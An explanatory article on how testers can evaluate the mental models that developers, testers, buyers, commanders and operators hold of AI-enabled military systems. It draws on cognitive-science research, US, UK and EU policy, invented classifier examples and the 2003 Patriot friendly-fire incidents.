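# Stakeholders' mental models of AI-enabled systems and how to evaluate them

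## What a mental model is and why testers measure it

A mental model is a person's working beliefs about a system, which they use to infer what the system is doing now and predict what it will do next. People can form one without training. Anyone who has used a lift or a thermostat has some idea of how it will respond, and acts on that idea whether or not it is right.

An AI-enabled system is a complete system, including its hardware, software and procedures, in which AI performs at least one function. Many people make decisions about such a system, and most see only a little of its behaviour. These stakeholders include the developers who build it, the testers who try it out, the acquisition staff who decide whether to buy it, and the operators who use it directly to do a task. They also include the commander, who decides where and under what limits to use it and is responsible for the result.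 Any of them can hold false beliefs about the system, even when it works exactly as its designers intended.

The US Department of Defense has described the problem most explicitly. In April 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued guidance on human systems integration, the branch of engineering that fits a system to the people who use it. In the office's example, an operator uses a classifier, which is software that labels the vehicles in overhead video. The classifier always returns its best guess, but the operator believes it can also return "I don't know". The operator therefore takes any label as a sign that the software has recognised the vehicle, and the example ends with an attack on a school bus.

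Some invented figures make the mechanism plain. Suppose the developers gave the classifier four labels: car, truck, tank and rocket launcher. For every vehicle it computes a score for each label, the four scores add up to 1, and the label with the highest score goes on the screen. There is no label for a bus. A long, boxy vehicle drives into view and the scores come out at 0.07 for car, 0.38 for truck, 0.13 for tank and 0.42 for rocket launcher. The screen reads "rocket launcher". Nothing has malfunctioned, and a repair crew would find nothing to fix. (Engineers call the trained software a "model" too, which is unfortunate. The mental model is the one in the operator's head.)

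### Where the idea comes from

Accounts of mental models usually start with the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who argued in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that one of the most fundamental properties of thought is its power to predict events. He broke the process into three steps. A person translates an outside event into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to new ones, and translates the result back into the world, for instance by building a bridge to the design. Craik compared this with Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output follows the height of the tide. A creature with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can try out an action there, which takes less effort than trying it for real.

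Craik thought a mental model only has to work like the thing it represents in the aspects that matter at the moment. Because the two differ, the model is bound to break down somewhere. Anyone assessing an operator's beliefs can therefore assume there is such a failure and try to find it.

Forty years later, in 1983, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described in *Some Observations on Mental Models* how people used calculators, text editors and other machines. He found their understanding "surprisingly meager". It was full of gaps and easily forgotten, and people confused similar devices with one another. His calculator users pressed the CLEAR key several times before starting a new problem, even on machines that did not need clearing. They explained that a press sometimes fails to register, or that the machine had several registers to clear. The habit was harmless, worked on every calculator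 they owned, and saved them from remembering which machine was which. These were observations of people thinking aloud, some of them informal, and Norman gives no counts. He concluded that a mental model need not be technically accurate, and usually isn't, but must be functional, meaning that it gets the person to a workable result. This standard also applies to AI, with the reservation that a wrong belief about a targeting aid may do great harm, unlike an extra press of CLEAR.

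Norman also introduced a useful notation, in which *t* is the target system, C(*t*) is the accurate description of it that a designer or teacher draws up, and M(*t*) is the user's own mental model of it. C(M(*t*)) is the researcher's account of what the user believes. An assessor only ever has this account, and a set of interview notes can be wrong about an operator's beliefs just as the operator can be wrong about the classifier.

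By the mid-1980s, engineers and psychologists used the term "mental model" freely but seldom defined it. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, reviewed both fields' literature to find what the uses had in common. They defined mental models by their purpose, as the mechanisms people use to describe what a system is for and what it looks like, explain how it works and what state it is in, and predict its future states. The school bus operator could describe the classifier's purpose and could probably have explained fairly well why it labels a tank "tank", but he would have failed to make the one prediction that mattered.

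Rouse and Morris worried that if "mental model" covers everything a person knows, researchers will conclude only that people have to know something to do their jobs, which is obvious. They conceded that their definition did not entirely remove this difficulty. Testers can get around it by focusing on the third purpose, prediction. A person predicts what the system will do in a stated case, and the tester marks the prediction right or wrong by checking what the system does. The tester can do this without settling what a mental model is.

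### Knowing what a system does and knowing how it works

A functional model is a person's understanding of what a system will do, such as what happens when they press a button. A structural model is their understanding of how the system works inside. *Mental models*, a page of UC Irvine course notes, gives the conventional view that functional models are good enough for everyday use, while structural models help when something breaks but are hard to learn from use alone.

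People seem to know much more about how to use a device than about how it works inside. In *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, the psychologist David Kieras (1985) described a study in which students wrote down from memory what they knew about everyday electronic devices, such as television sets. They agreed closely about what each device was for and how to operate it. Their accounts of the inner workings were sketchy and inconsistent, and worse for more complicated devices. In an earlier study, even experts, many of them former military electronics technicians, tended not to mention the inner workings when describing equipment, though Kieras suspected that this was partly because the study was done face to face.

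Intuitions conflict about whether the missing knowledge matters. Almost everyone can make a telephone call, and very few people could explain how the exchange works. Yet it seems obvious that someone who understands a machine will handle it better. Kieras and Bovair (1983) tested this in two experiments, reported in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* and later in a journal version (Kieras and Bovair, 1984).

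Their device was a small control panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The task was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal conditions and eight for various malfunctions, through the same step-by-step training. Before this training, the experimenters told half of them that the panel controlled the phasers on the Starship Enterprise. They also showed this group a diagram in which power ran from the ship to an energy booster, then to two accumulators, and from the accumulator chosen with the selector to the phasers. This group had to answer every question in a quiz on the diagram before going on. The other half learned the procedures by rote.

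In the second experiment, ten new people, five per group, received no procedures and had to work them out while thinking aloud.

| Measure | With the device diagram | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Training time per procedure | 194 s | 270 s |
| Errors per procedure while learning | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Correct procedures, all memory tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after one week | 78% | 71% |
| Available shortcuts taken after one week | 48% | 16% |
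| Time to carry out a taught procedure | 16.8 s | 20.1 s |
| Actions tried per malfunction (second experiment, first two runs) | 8.8 | 16.9 |

The diagram clearly helped, but more on some procedures than others. Learning it took 1,141 seconds and saved about 760 seconds of training across the ten procedures, so it did not reduce total training time. Much of the saving came from the first two procedures in which an accumulator had failed and the person had to switch to the other. The rote group took two to three times as long as the diagram group to learn these. On most of the other procedures, the two groups' training times did not differ reliably.

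The diagram seems to have sometimes hurt performance. A common mistake in the group that had studied it was to conclude from the lights that the device could not work and never press the firing button. This mistake made up 28% of that group's errors, compared with 5% of the rote group's. When the phasers themselves were broken, a lit indicator showed that the main accumulator was working, so trying the second one was pointless, but most people in both groups tried it anyway.

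In the second experiment, the rote group tried 23.1 actions per situation on the first run through the malfunctions, and the diagram group tried 9.2. The rote group tried more because it worked by trial and error, and some of its members decided that the device was random or that the experimenter was tricking them. The device was small enough for experience to close the gap, and by its third run the rote group tried 8.2 actions per situation, about the same as the diagram group on its second.

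Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works inside helps when a person has to work out what to do and the knowledge makes that inference possible. This knowledge can be quite superficial. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras found that information helped when people could infer the exact procedures from it, and that information about the system's overall function or general principles was not important. Knowing how a device works inside doesn't help someone who already knows the procedure or is using a device as simple to operate as a telephone.

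This gives a reasonable rule for deciding what to teach people about a classifier and what to ask them. "It is a neural network that learned from a large set of labelled images" is true and structural, but it doesn't help an operator predict what the classifier will do with a bus. "It has to choose one of four labels" is also structural, and from it an operator can work out that a bus, an ambulance or a combine harvester will get one of those four labels. The operator still can't work out *which* label, and in this the classifier differs from the phaser panel. The panel had ten situations, and the correct response to each followed from the Enterprise diagram. No wall chart could do the same for a computer-vision model. Such models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally have no straightforward interpretation, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test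 and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

### Boundary awareness, situational awareness, trust and explanation

Four other terms turn up in the same documents, and a tester who measures one of them has not thereby measured a mental model.

Boundary awareness is knowledge of the conditions under which a system works well, works badly or is uncertain. For example, an operator has it if she knows that the vehicle classifier becomes unreliable at dusk, when long shadows cross the road. Boundary awareness is arguably the most valuable part of a mental model, but it is only one part. The same operator could still wrongly believe that the software can decline to answer.

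Situational awareness is knowledge of what is happening now. An operator has good situational awareness if they know that there are three vehicles on the road, that the middle one has stopped beside a school and that the video is running a few seconds late. This knowledge goes out of date within minutes, whereas a mental model lasts from one mission to the next. A mental model affects situational awareness because people rely on their beliefs about what a display means when they read it. In the bus case, a false belief about the software led to a false belief about the road.

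Confusing a mental model with trust does more damage, because trust is so easy to ask about. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on something, whereas reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. A commander may trust the classifier because his predecessor spoke well of it, yet have no idea how it handles a vehicle it has not encountered before. Another may understand it thoroughly and therefore trust it very little. Testers can't tell from a high rating on a trust questionnaire whether someone has a good mental model or none.

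An explanation is something that a person or software provides, such as a picture highlighting the part of the image that most affected the label. The mental model is what the recipient believes afterwards. An operator might find the highlighted roof of the bus convincing and still think that the classifier would have indicated any uncertainty. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research on explanation for an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. For studying mental models rather than the explanations themselves, they saw promise in asking people to predict what the AI will decide and interviewing them afterwards.

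### Why performance figures are not enough

Defence organisations divide testing into two broad kinds. Developmental testing finds and fixes faults during design. In operational testing, representative users try the system under realistic conditions. A high-level document called the test and evaluation strategy covers both, setting out what the testers will test, how, with what resources, and which decisions the results will inform.

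CDAO wrote its April 2024 guidance for the people who draft that strategy. CDAO (2024) announced it on May 20 as one of four frameworks; the others cover AI model testing, systems integration and operational testing. The office wants the strategy to evaluate stakeholders' understanding as well as the system's performance. The strategy should specify whose beliefs the testers will examine (not only those of operators), what those people must be able to predict, and how the testers will measure whether they can. The office also links how predictable a system can be to its architecture.

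A stakeholder's mental model has to yield useful predictions, but it does not have to be complete. This is Norman's standard, and Kieras and Bovair's results support it, since a crude diagram of a fictional weapon was enough to halve the number of actions people tried. An operator who knows the right four or five facts about the classifier can meet this standard, and an engineer who can list its layers might still fall short of it.

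Testers measure mental models mainly because no test covers every condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle classifier is again being tested, this time on twelve types of vehicle at six altitudes, in five kinds of light, five of weather and four of terrain, with four degrees of concealment. That makes 28,800 combinations. At thirty video clips for each, the testers would need 864,000 clips, and they would still miss every type of vehicle not on their list. The Department of Defense accepts in its guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include the components' sensitivity to small changes in input and the complex way their outputs depend on the training data. Developers also change the configuration often. Success in trials is therefore weaker evidence than usual that the system will work.

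A commander who has had good results with a classifier in open country may be ordered to use it over a port, where its performance has not been measured. His decisions, good or bad, will then rest on his own idea of what the software responds to and where it is likely to go wrong.

Operational testing measures real users and the system together, so it reveals some misunderstandings, but it can miss others. Suppose a classifier labels every vehicle as a car, truck, tank or rocket launcher, and the trial includes only those four types. One operator knows that the classifier always picks a label, and another believes that it can abstain. They see the same screens, make the same decisions and get the same score. The false belief makes no difference until another type of vehicle appears, after the trial is over. Testers could have found the false belief quickly by asking both operators beforehand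 what the screen would show for a school bus.

A better objection is that the developers should just fix the classifier, perhaps by having it display "unknown" whenever the top score falls below some threshold. That would often be right, and it is a good argument for asking about people's beliefs during developmental testing, while the design can still change. The same guidebook names human-systems integration and calibrated trust among the areas where testing is critical to avoid costly rework. Testers would still need to ask about beliefs after the fix, though. With a threshold of 0.40, the bus in the invented example is still labeled a rocket launcher, and the operator now has a much better reason to believe that the software would have displayed "unknown" if the label were unreliable.

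## Deciding what each stakeholder needs to understand

If a test and evaluation strategy states only that everyone must "understand the system", the testers have nothing to measure. They need to know what a particular person must be able to predict, and how precisely. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires project teams to identify the groups of people who deal with an AI system, analyse each group's tasks, and work out from those tasks how much understanding the group needs. It leaves open how to do that last step. One way is to go through the decisions a person makes and turn each into a prediction that the person has to get right.

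### From a decision to a prediction

The first step is to list the decisions each stakeholder makes, writing each as a choice between actions, such as "act on the label or ask for a second look." "Oversee the classifier" is not specific enough, because it names a responsibility without saying what the person must choose between. A decision can come off the list if the person would choose the same action whatever they believed about the software.

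For each remaining choice, the evaluator asks what the person would have to expect of the system to prefer one action to the other, then turns that expectation into a question whose answer can be checked against the system's behaviour. "What will the screen show when an ambulance drives into view?" is a better question than "Do you understand the classifier's limits?" because anyone with access to the classifier can mark the answer.

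The decision also fixes how much detail and accuracy the person needs, and sometimes a little arithmetic will do it. Suppose that an operator can act on a label at once or check it first. Let *p* be the chance that the label is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong label, *c* the cost of checking, and *d* the share of wrong labels that the check catches. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

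Suppose, hypothetically, that a check takes two minutes and catches every error, and that a wrong label sends a patrol on a forty-minute detour. Checking then saves time on average when the classifier's error rate is above 2/40, or 5%. Suppose the actual rate is 2% in daylight and 7% at dusk. An operator who thinks the dusk rate is 20% is off by thirteen points but still checks when she should, while a colleague who thinks it is 4% is off by only three points but doesn't check. Operators therefore need to know which conditions have error rates above 5%, but not the rates to the nearest point.

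They also need to know how often the check catches wrong labels. If it catches only half of them, the threshold doubles to 10% and the dusk check is no longer worthwhile. If "checking" means running the same clip through the same software again, *d* is close to zero and the operator is wasting her two minutes at any error rate. If a wrong label could get people killed, the threshold drops to almost zero and she should check every label. Knowing about dusk then doesn't affect that decision, but it is still very important that she knows what the check can miss.

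The final step is to identify the harm that follows when a stakeholder expects too much or too little of the system. An operator who overestimates the classifier acts on a wrong label, and one who underestimates it ignores a correct label, which may have marked a real rocket launcher. The greater the harm, the more certain testers need to be of what the person believes.

Sometimes nobody has measured the system under the relevant conditions, so the correct prediction is unknown and training can't teach it. Somebody then has to run the missing trial, or a commander has to rule out the decision that depends on the prediction.

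### Developers

Developers can change the system, so most of their predictions are about what a change will do. They choose the labels, collect the training images, set any thresholds and pick a remedy when the classifier fails, and each choice depends on what they believe causes the classifier's behavior.

Suppose that nearly every picture of a rocket launcher in the training set came from one desert exercise, filmed around noon. The classifier may have learned to recognize the shape of a launcher, or it may have learned to recognize pale sand and short shadows. Either way, it would give the training pictures the same labels. A developer who thinks it learned the shape will expect it to work on a wet road in November, and may respond to a failure there by building a bigger network. A developer who knows where the pictures came from will expect the failure and look for pictures taken in other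 conditions.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI, explains why this is hard. Programmers write the decision logic of conventional software by hand, whereas an AI model derives its logic from patterns in the training data. Its performance often depends heavily on operating conditions, in ways that are hard to anticipate. Different training runs on the same inputs can also produce different models, so a developer who says "we only retrained it" has given no reason to expect the same mistakes as before.

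Developers need enough detail to predict which labels a proposed change will improve, which it will make worse, and roughly by how much. For example, if they add a fifth label, "other", for buses, they should have a view before retraining on whether the model will also assign it to some trucks.

Developers also need to know the conditions of use, which they often learn second-hand. A team that trained its classifier on sharp, steady video will be poor at predicting how it performs with a shaky camera. If the aircraft carries only a small computer, someone will have to compress the model, and the manual has testers consider how compression affects it. JSP 936 requires British teams to define the operating context and communicate it to operators and risk owners. Developers supply much of that description, so if they misunderstand the system's limits, its readers will too.

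### Testers

When testers plan a trial, they leave out variations they expect not to matter. In the invented trial that needed 28,800 combinations of conditions, a tester who believes that terrain makes no difference can film over one kind instead of four, which leaves 7,200. If she is right, the smaller trial loses nothing. But if the classifier has learned to recognise sand and she films only in the desert, the trial cannot reveal the fault.

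So testers need to predict which factors will change the error rate and how well a test result will hold under other conditions. The Department of Defense tries to keep them from overestimating the latter. It requires that independent test data share no examples with the development data, be kept from the developers, and include kinds of examples that the training data lacked. Its manual also suggests judging a test's adequacy by how much its data differ from the training data and how closely they resemble the conditions in which the system will operate.

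These rules matter because clips from the same few flights share the same light, the same camera and often the same vehicles. In a hypothetical case, a classifier might score 94% on held-back clips from the training flights and 71% in another region. No one can expect a tester to predict the second score exactly, but she should expect it to be lower and have some idea whether the drop will be big enough to change what a commander may permit. Otherwise, she will report that the classifier "works in daylight" without adding that she tested it only over desert and from one altitude, and later readers will have no way to tell that those conditions are missing.

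### Acquisition staff

Acquisition staff decide whether to buy the system, what to put in the contract and whether to accept a new version. They work mostly from documents, so they have to predict how well other people's evidence will apply when their own service uses the system.

The manual's glossary defines the accuracy of an AI-enabled system as the percentage of correct outputs "over a specific dataset", so a buyer who hears "96% accurate" can't predict anything from the figure without knowing which dataset was used. Small samples can also mislead. Suppose a supplier reports no errors on thirty clips filmed at dusk. If the system's true error rate at dusk were 9.5%, it would still get all thirty right about one time in twenty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05), assuming the clips are independent of one another. Acquisition staff don't need to do this calculation, but they do need to understand that a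 system with no errors in thirty clips could still get about one in eleven wrong in the long run.

When the UK ministry buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle that contains AI, its teams must identify the "military delta", meaning the difference between the conditions the maker designed for and those the armed forces will meet, and test for drops in performance. The same idea applies to the video classifier, because software built to count traffic was not designed for drivers who hide their vehicles under nets.

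A buyer also needs to understand what the contract obliges the supplier to provide. Under the US manual, test organisations help the program manager write contracts that secure access to the training data, the model and the training method. Without such terms, the supplier may not have to hand these over later. The buyer also needs to write a retest of updates into the contract, because a new version can score higher overall and still get some vehicles wrong that the old one got right. He doesn't have to predict which vehicles, but he needs to know that the overall score won't show them. The manual makes the program manager responsible for a plan that includes the criteria for retesting after fielding.

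### Commanders

A commander makes his decisions before the mission and may have no further say once it starts. US policy requires human judgment over the use of force, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate on its own. The policy doesn't require a person to control each shot, though many readers assume it does. When the weapon operates on its own, the commander's judgment can be no better than his prediction of what it will do.

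For the video classifier, "where" is the hardest of these, because the same software, with the same error rates, can be useful in one place and useless in another. Let *N* be the number of vehicles that pass in a day, *k* the number that are rocket launchers, *t* the share of launchers the classifier labels correctly, and *f* the share of other vehicles it labels as launchers. The classifier will produce about *kt* true launcher labels and (*N* − *k*)*f* false ones a day.

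Suppose *t* is 90% and *f* is 1%, which are again invented figures. In open country, with 50 vehicles a day, 4 of them launchers, the commander can expect 3.6 true launcher labels and 0.46 false ones a day. On most days every launcher label will be right. Over a port with 2,000 vehicles a day and the same 4 launchers, he can expect 3.6 true labels and about 20 false ones, so more than four in five launcher labels are wrong even though the software is the same. A commander whose mental model is "it mistakes one vehicle in a hundred" plus a good month in open country will greatly overestimate how reliable the launcher labels are over the port.

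He therefore needs a rough estimate of errors per day for each kind of place. He doesn't need to know the network's architecture, or even the formula if a staff officer can apply it for him. He also needs to know what the operators can do about twenty false alarms, since the risk he accepts depends on how many they will catch. People may die in a strike on the wrong vehicle if he underestimates the errors, and he may forbid a tool that would have found the launchers if he overestimates them.

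### Operators

An operator chooses hundreds of times whether to rely on the label, check it or override it, often with only seconds to decide. According to the Department of Defense, operational testers should evaluate how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, both within its operating envelope (the conditions it is meant for) and when it leaves that envelope. They should also evaluate whether the user can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time.

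The classifier's operator must know that the software always picks one of its four labels, even for a bus, which fits none of them. She must also know which conditions put the error rate above her threshold for checking, and recognise those conditions when they occur. Recognising them is harder than listing them, because shadows lengthen gradually and she gets no alert at dusk.

A user who overrides a label also needs to predict where the change will take effect, and testers could easily forget to ask about this. If she rejects "rocket launcher" on her own screen after the software has passed the label to a shared map, a commander may still see a launcher that she believes she has removed.

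The table applies the whole procedure to the classifier, with one decision for each role. All its figures are invented.

| Role | Decision | Required prediction | Detail and accuracy needed | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Add a fifth label, "other"? | Which vehicles that now get the right label will move to "other" | Direction and rough size of the change for each label | The fix hides real trucks or tanks, and the written limits mislead everyone else |
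| Tester | Film over one terrain or four? | Whether errors rise or fall with terrain | Enough to spot a change that would alter the commander's limits | The trial misses a fault and the report claims too much |
| Acquisition staff | Accept version 2 without a new trial? | Whether version 2 can fail on vehicles that version 1 got right | Yes or no, and which missions depend on those vehicles | The service fields new errors under an old approval |
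| Commander | Permit use over the port? | How many launcher labels to expect in a day, and how many will be false | Rough counts: about 24 labels, 20 of them false | A strike on civilians, or launchers missed because he banned a useful tool |
| Operator | Rely, check or override? | What the screen will show for a bus; whether errors exceed 5% in this light; what a check will catch | The right side of the threshold, within seconds; no error on the four-label rule | She passes on a false target, or dismisses a real one |

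### What US policy requires

US policy requires understanding in several places but mostly doesn't specify how much. The best-known example is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an article from the department's news service, commanders and operators who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the applicable safety rules. To help them, the directive requires adequate training, tactics, techniques and procedures, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes, so that they understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The directive covers two of the five roles and doesn't set a level of understanding that either must reach.

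The directive may not cover the vehicle classifier. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the classifier only puts labels on a screen. But the directive also governs semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so the answer depends largely on whether a weapon system uses the labels. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the definition to any software that selects and engages targets, including software that directs a force of drones. It then describes the extended definition more broadly, as covering any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. The classifier would probably fit that description but not the proposed definition itself.

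The directive's wording is also subject to change. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates its latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Breaking Defense quoted Shanahan, a veteran of such Pentagon deliberations, who thought the deadline feasible for modest changes but too tight for an overhaul. There were already signs that the department might loosen its rules. In January, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. Anyone writing a test strategy in late 2026 should check the department's directives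 website for the version in force and cite it by date. The requirements for training and appropriate care described above come from the 2023 text.

The "traceable" principle covers more people. It is one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020, along with responsible, equitable, reliable and governable. It calls for "relevant personnel" to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and how to operate it. All five roles could count as relevant. But a program office can comply by deciding for itself who is relevant and what understanding is appropriate. The decision list is meant to settle both questions. The June 2026 memorandum doesn't mention the five principles, so it doesn't explicitly withdraw them. It lists reliable, robust, steerable and controllable as its own qualities for AI.

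The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That depends on people as much as on software, since an operator who wrongly believes the classifier can abstain will see nothing to correct. The memorandum also orders a curriculum to keep relevant staff up to date on AI's capabilities and limitations. This general knowledge is useful, but an officer could do very well in such a course and still not know that this classifier has four labels.

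Manual 5000.101, in effect since 9 December 2024, comes closest to a testable requirement. Its human-machine integration measures include the user's ability to predict the system, usability, the user's confidence in the system and the quality of the instructions. It lists interpretability separately, defined as the degree to which humans can interpret the model's decisions. Separating interpretability from predictability is sensible, because a model can be fairly interpretable to an engineer who has time to study it while the user can't predict it at all.

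The manual relies mainly on documents to inform every stakeholder except the user. The test strategy must include model cards, which are short documents that give a model's capabilities, limitations and performance figures. None of the listed measures checks whether the acquisition staff or the commander drew the right conclusions from the card. Checking that requires different methods from watching an operator at a screen.

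The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and expressly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense promised to extend it when test procedures for these matured. The manual therefore covers the vehicle classifier but not a language model that writes the commander a summary of the same video, though the summary may be harder to predict. Yet it tells testers to plan for hallucinations, a fault usually associated with generative AI. Like the directive, the manual falls under the memorandum's order to revise all relevant policies and review them annually, so its date needs checking too.

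### Britain and the European Union

JSP 936 is broader and more candid than the US documents. It covers AI such as object recognition for surveillance, reinforcement learning and large language models. Its "understanding" principle requires the relevant individuals to understand AI systems and their outputs appropriately, and requires teams to design the systems so that they can. Stakeholders can include regulators, allied forces and civilians as well as the people who build and use the system.

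The ministry uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Teams *must* work out what each group needs to understand. The principle also requires them to design for understanding, but the detailed paragraphs only recommend that they fit explanations to those needs and provide suitable ways to reach that understanding. A project could therefore complete the analysis without acting on it and argue that it had complied.

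The UK Ministry of Defence also concedes that it can be difficult or impossible to explain an individual decision in human terms. It holds that performance is what matters, and that people can use testing to understand the overall level of risk and decide whether to use the system. This is a good answer for a commander deciding about a whole deployment, but a much weaker one for an operator assessing a single label, because she can't tell from an overall error rate whether that label is wrong. She needs to know at least the conditions in which errors cluster.

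A cover note to the directive describes many of the requirements as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the supporting tools were still being developed. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, so a review was due by November 2026, and British teams, like American ones, have reason to check for a newer edition.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI, is a useful comparison, although the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Once its duties take effect, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or stop the system. These requirements nearly match the operator's row of the table, but Article 14 also requires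 overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They therefore need a mental model of themselves as well as of the system. Article 14 covers little of what buyers or testers need to understand.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning separates the explanations that engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need from those that end users need during operation. An investigator can spend weeks on how a system reached one output, but a pilot needs relevant information at the right level of detail and at the right moment. Any statement of what a person must predict should therefore include how quickly they must predict it, because an operator who takes five minutes to work out the right answer has failed if the vehicle passes in ten seconds.

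### What people want explained

Regulators start from what people ought to understand. *Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and colleagues, 2023) instead reports interviews with senior and mid-career professionals, who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, about what they wanted to know. The researchers turned the answers into a "playbook" for designers that lists what people in various roles want from an explanation and what to be careful about.

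Only about half of the people interviewed said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. They wanted to know how the system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Many did not expect to learn this from the software. They needed access to other people, such as an engineer or a vendor they trusted, to form a mental model that satisfied them. Some also had to explain the system to somebody else, which takes more than understanding it well enough for oneself.

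Given that last finding, the list of decisions for several roles should also include what to tell other people. An acquisition officer briefing a commander has to predict what he will conclude from "96% accurate", because he may misunderstand the figure even if she understands it. The interest in failures also fits the procedure well, since decisions to check, restrict or refuse a system all depend on where it goes wrong.

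Interviews are much less reliable as a guide to what people need to know. An operator who wrongly believes that the classifier can answer "I don't know" has no reason to ask whether it can, so she may want no further explanation even though she may need one more than anyone else. Interviews are good for finding out what decisions people make and whom they ask when unsure. The list of required predictions should come from those decisions and from what the system does.

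### One job title, different decisions

One objection is that a table with five rows makes people look more alike than they are. "Operator" might mean an analyst who writes a weekly report or a sergeant who passes targets to a gun crew. "Commander" might mean the head of a small detachment or of a whole theatre. In a small unit, one officer may both set the limits and operate the system. Hoffman and colleagues found in their interviews that people often held several roles and had different goals in each.

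The objection is correct about the table, but the procedure still works because each person's decisions determine what they need to understand. The analyst who writes weekly reports can tolerate an occasional wrong label, but she needs to know whether errors are frequent enough to distort her totals. The sergeant needs to know about the bus. Almost none of the predictions they need to make are the same, even though they have the same job title. The officer with two jobs has to meet the requirements in both rows. Conversely, a developer who is on call to switch the classifier off during a mission needs an operator's knowledge because he has taken on an operator's decision.

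People also differ in experience, which is easy to confuse with a difference in what they need to understand. A former image analyst and a new recruit making the same decision at the same screen need to get the same predictions right. The recruit will probably need more teaching, though the analyst may have more to unlearn if she spent ten years with software that did display "unknown".

Official procedures list only official decisions. An operator who has found the classifier dependable may start relying on it alone to monitor the road while she catches up on her log. Nobody authorised this, so nobody wrote down what she needs to know to do it safely. Whoever lists what stakeholders need to understand should spend a shift or two beside them to find such unofficial decisions.

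## How wrong beliefs about a system have caused accidents

The school bus strike is hypothetical, but false beliefs about automated systems have contributed to real deaths. Two well-documented cases are the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Both involve conventional automation, not machine learning. Engineers wrote the rules that determined when Patriot fired and when the 737 MAX pushed its nose down, so someone could have looked them up and told everyone else what to expect. The vehicle classifier learned to label buses from data, so the people who depend on it have no such rules to look up.

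### Patriot, 2003

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies each track and fires interceptors. An operator has to authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a first-hand account of how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that Patriot's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work much lower, where the sky is more cluttered and a track is easier to misidentify.

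Early studies suggested that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army fielded the system in 1984, it advised crews not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army concluded that it could trust the automatic mode. Hawley warned system and training developers against this conclusion in 1992 but "got nowhere". The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

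Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes three friendly fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003. In one, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that the software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. In another, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F-18 after the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The two shootdowns killed three aircrew. In the third incident, a US aircrew fired on a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy missile site.

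In the F-18 case, an officer misjudged how the system would respond to his order. After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby but leave the software in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced the false track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but because the software was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a missile but found the F-18 instead.

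Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what readying a launcher would do. When commanders introduced the standby procedure, a tester could have asked him, "If there is a track on the screen and the launchers come to ready, what happens next?" A wrong answer would have exposed a false belief, but a lapse of memory would probably have shown up only in a rehearsal under time pressure.

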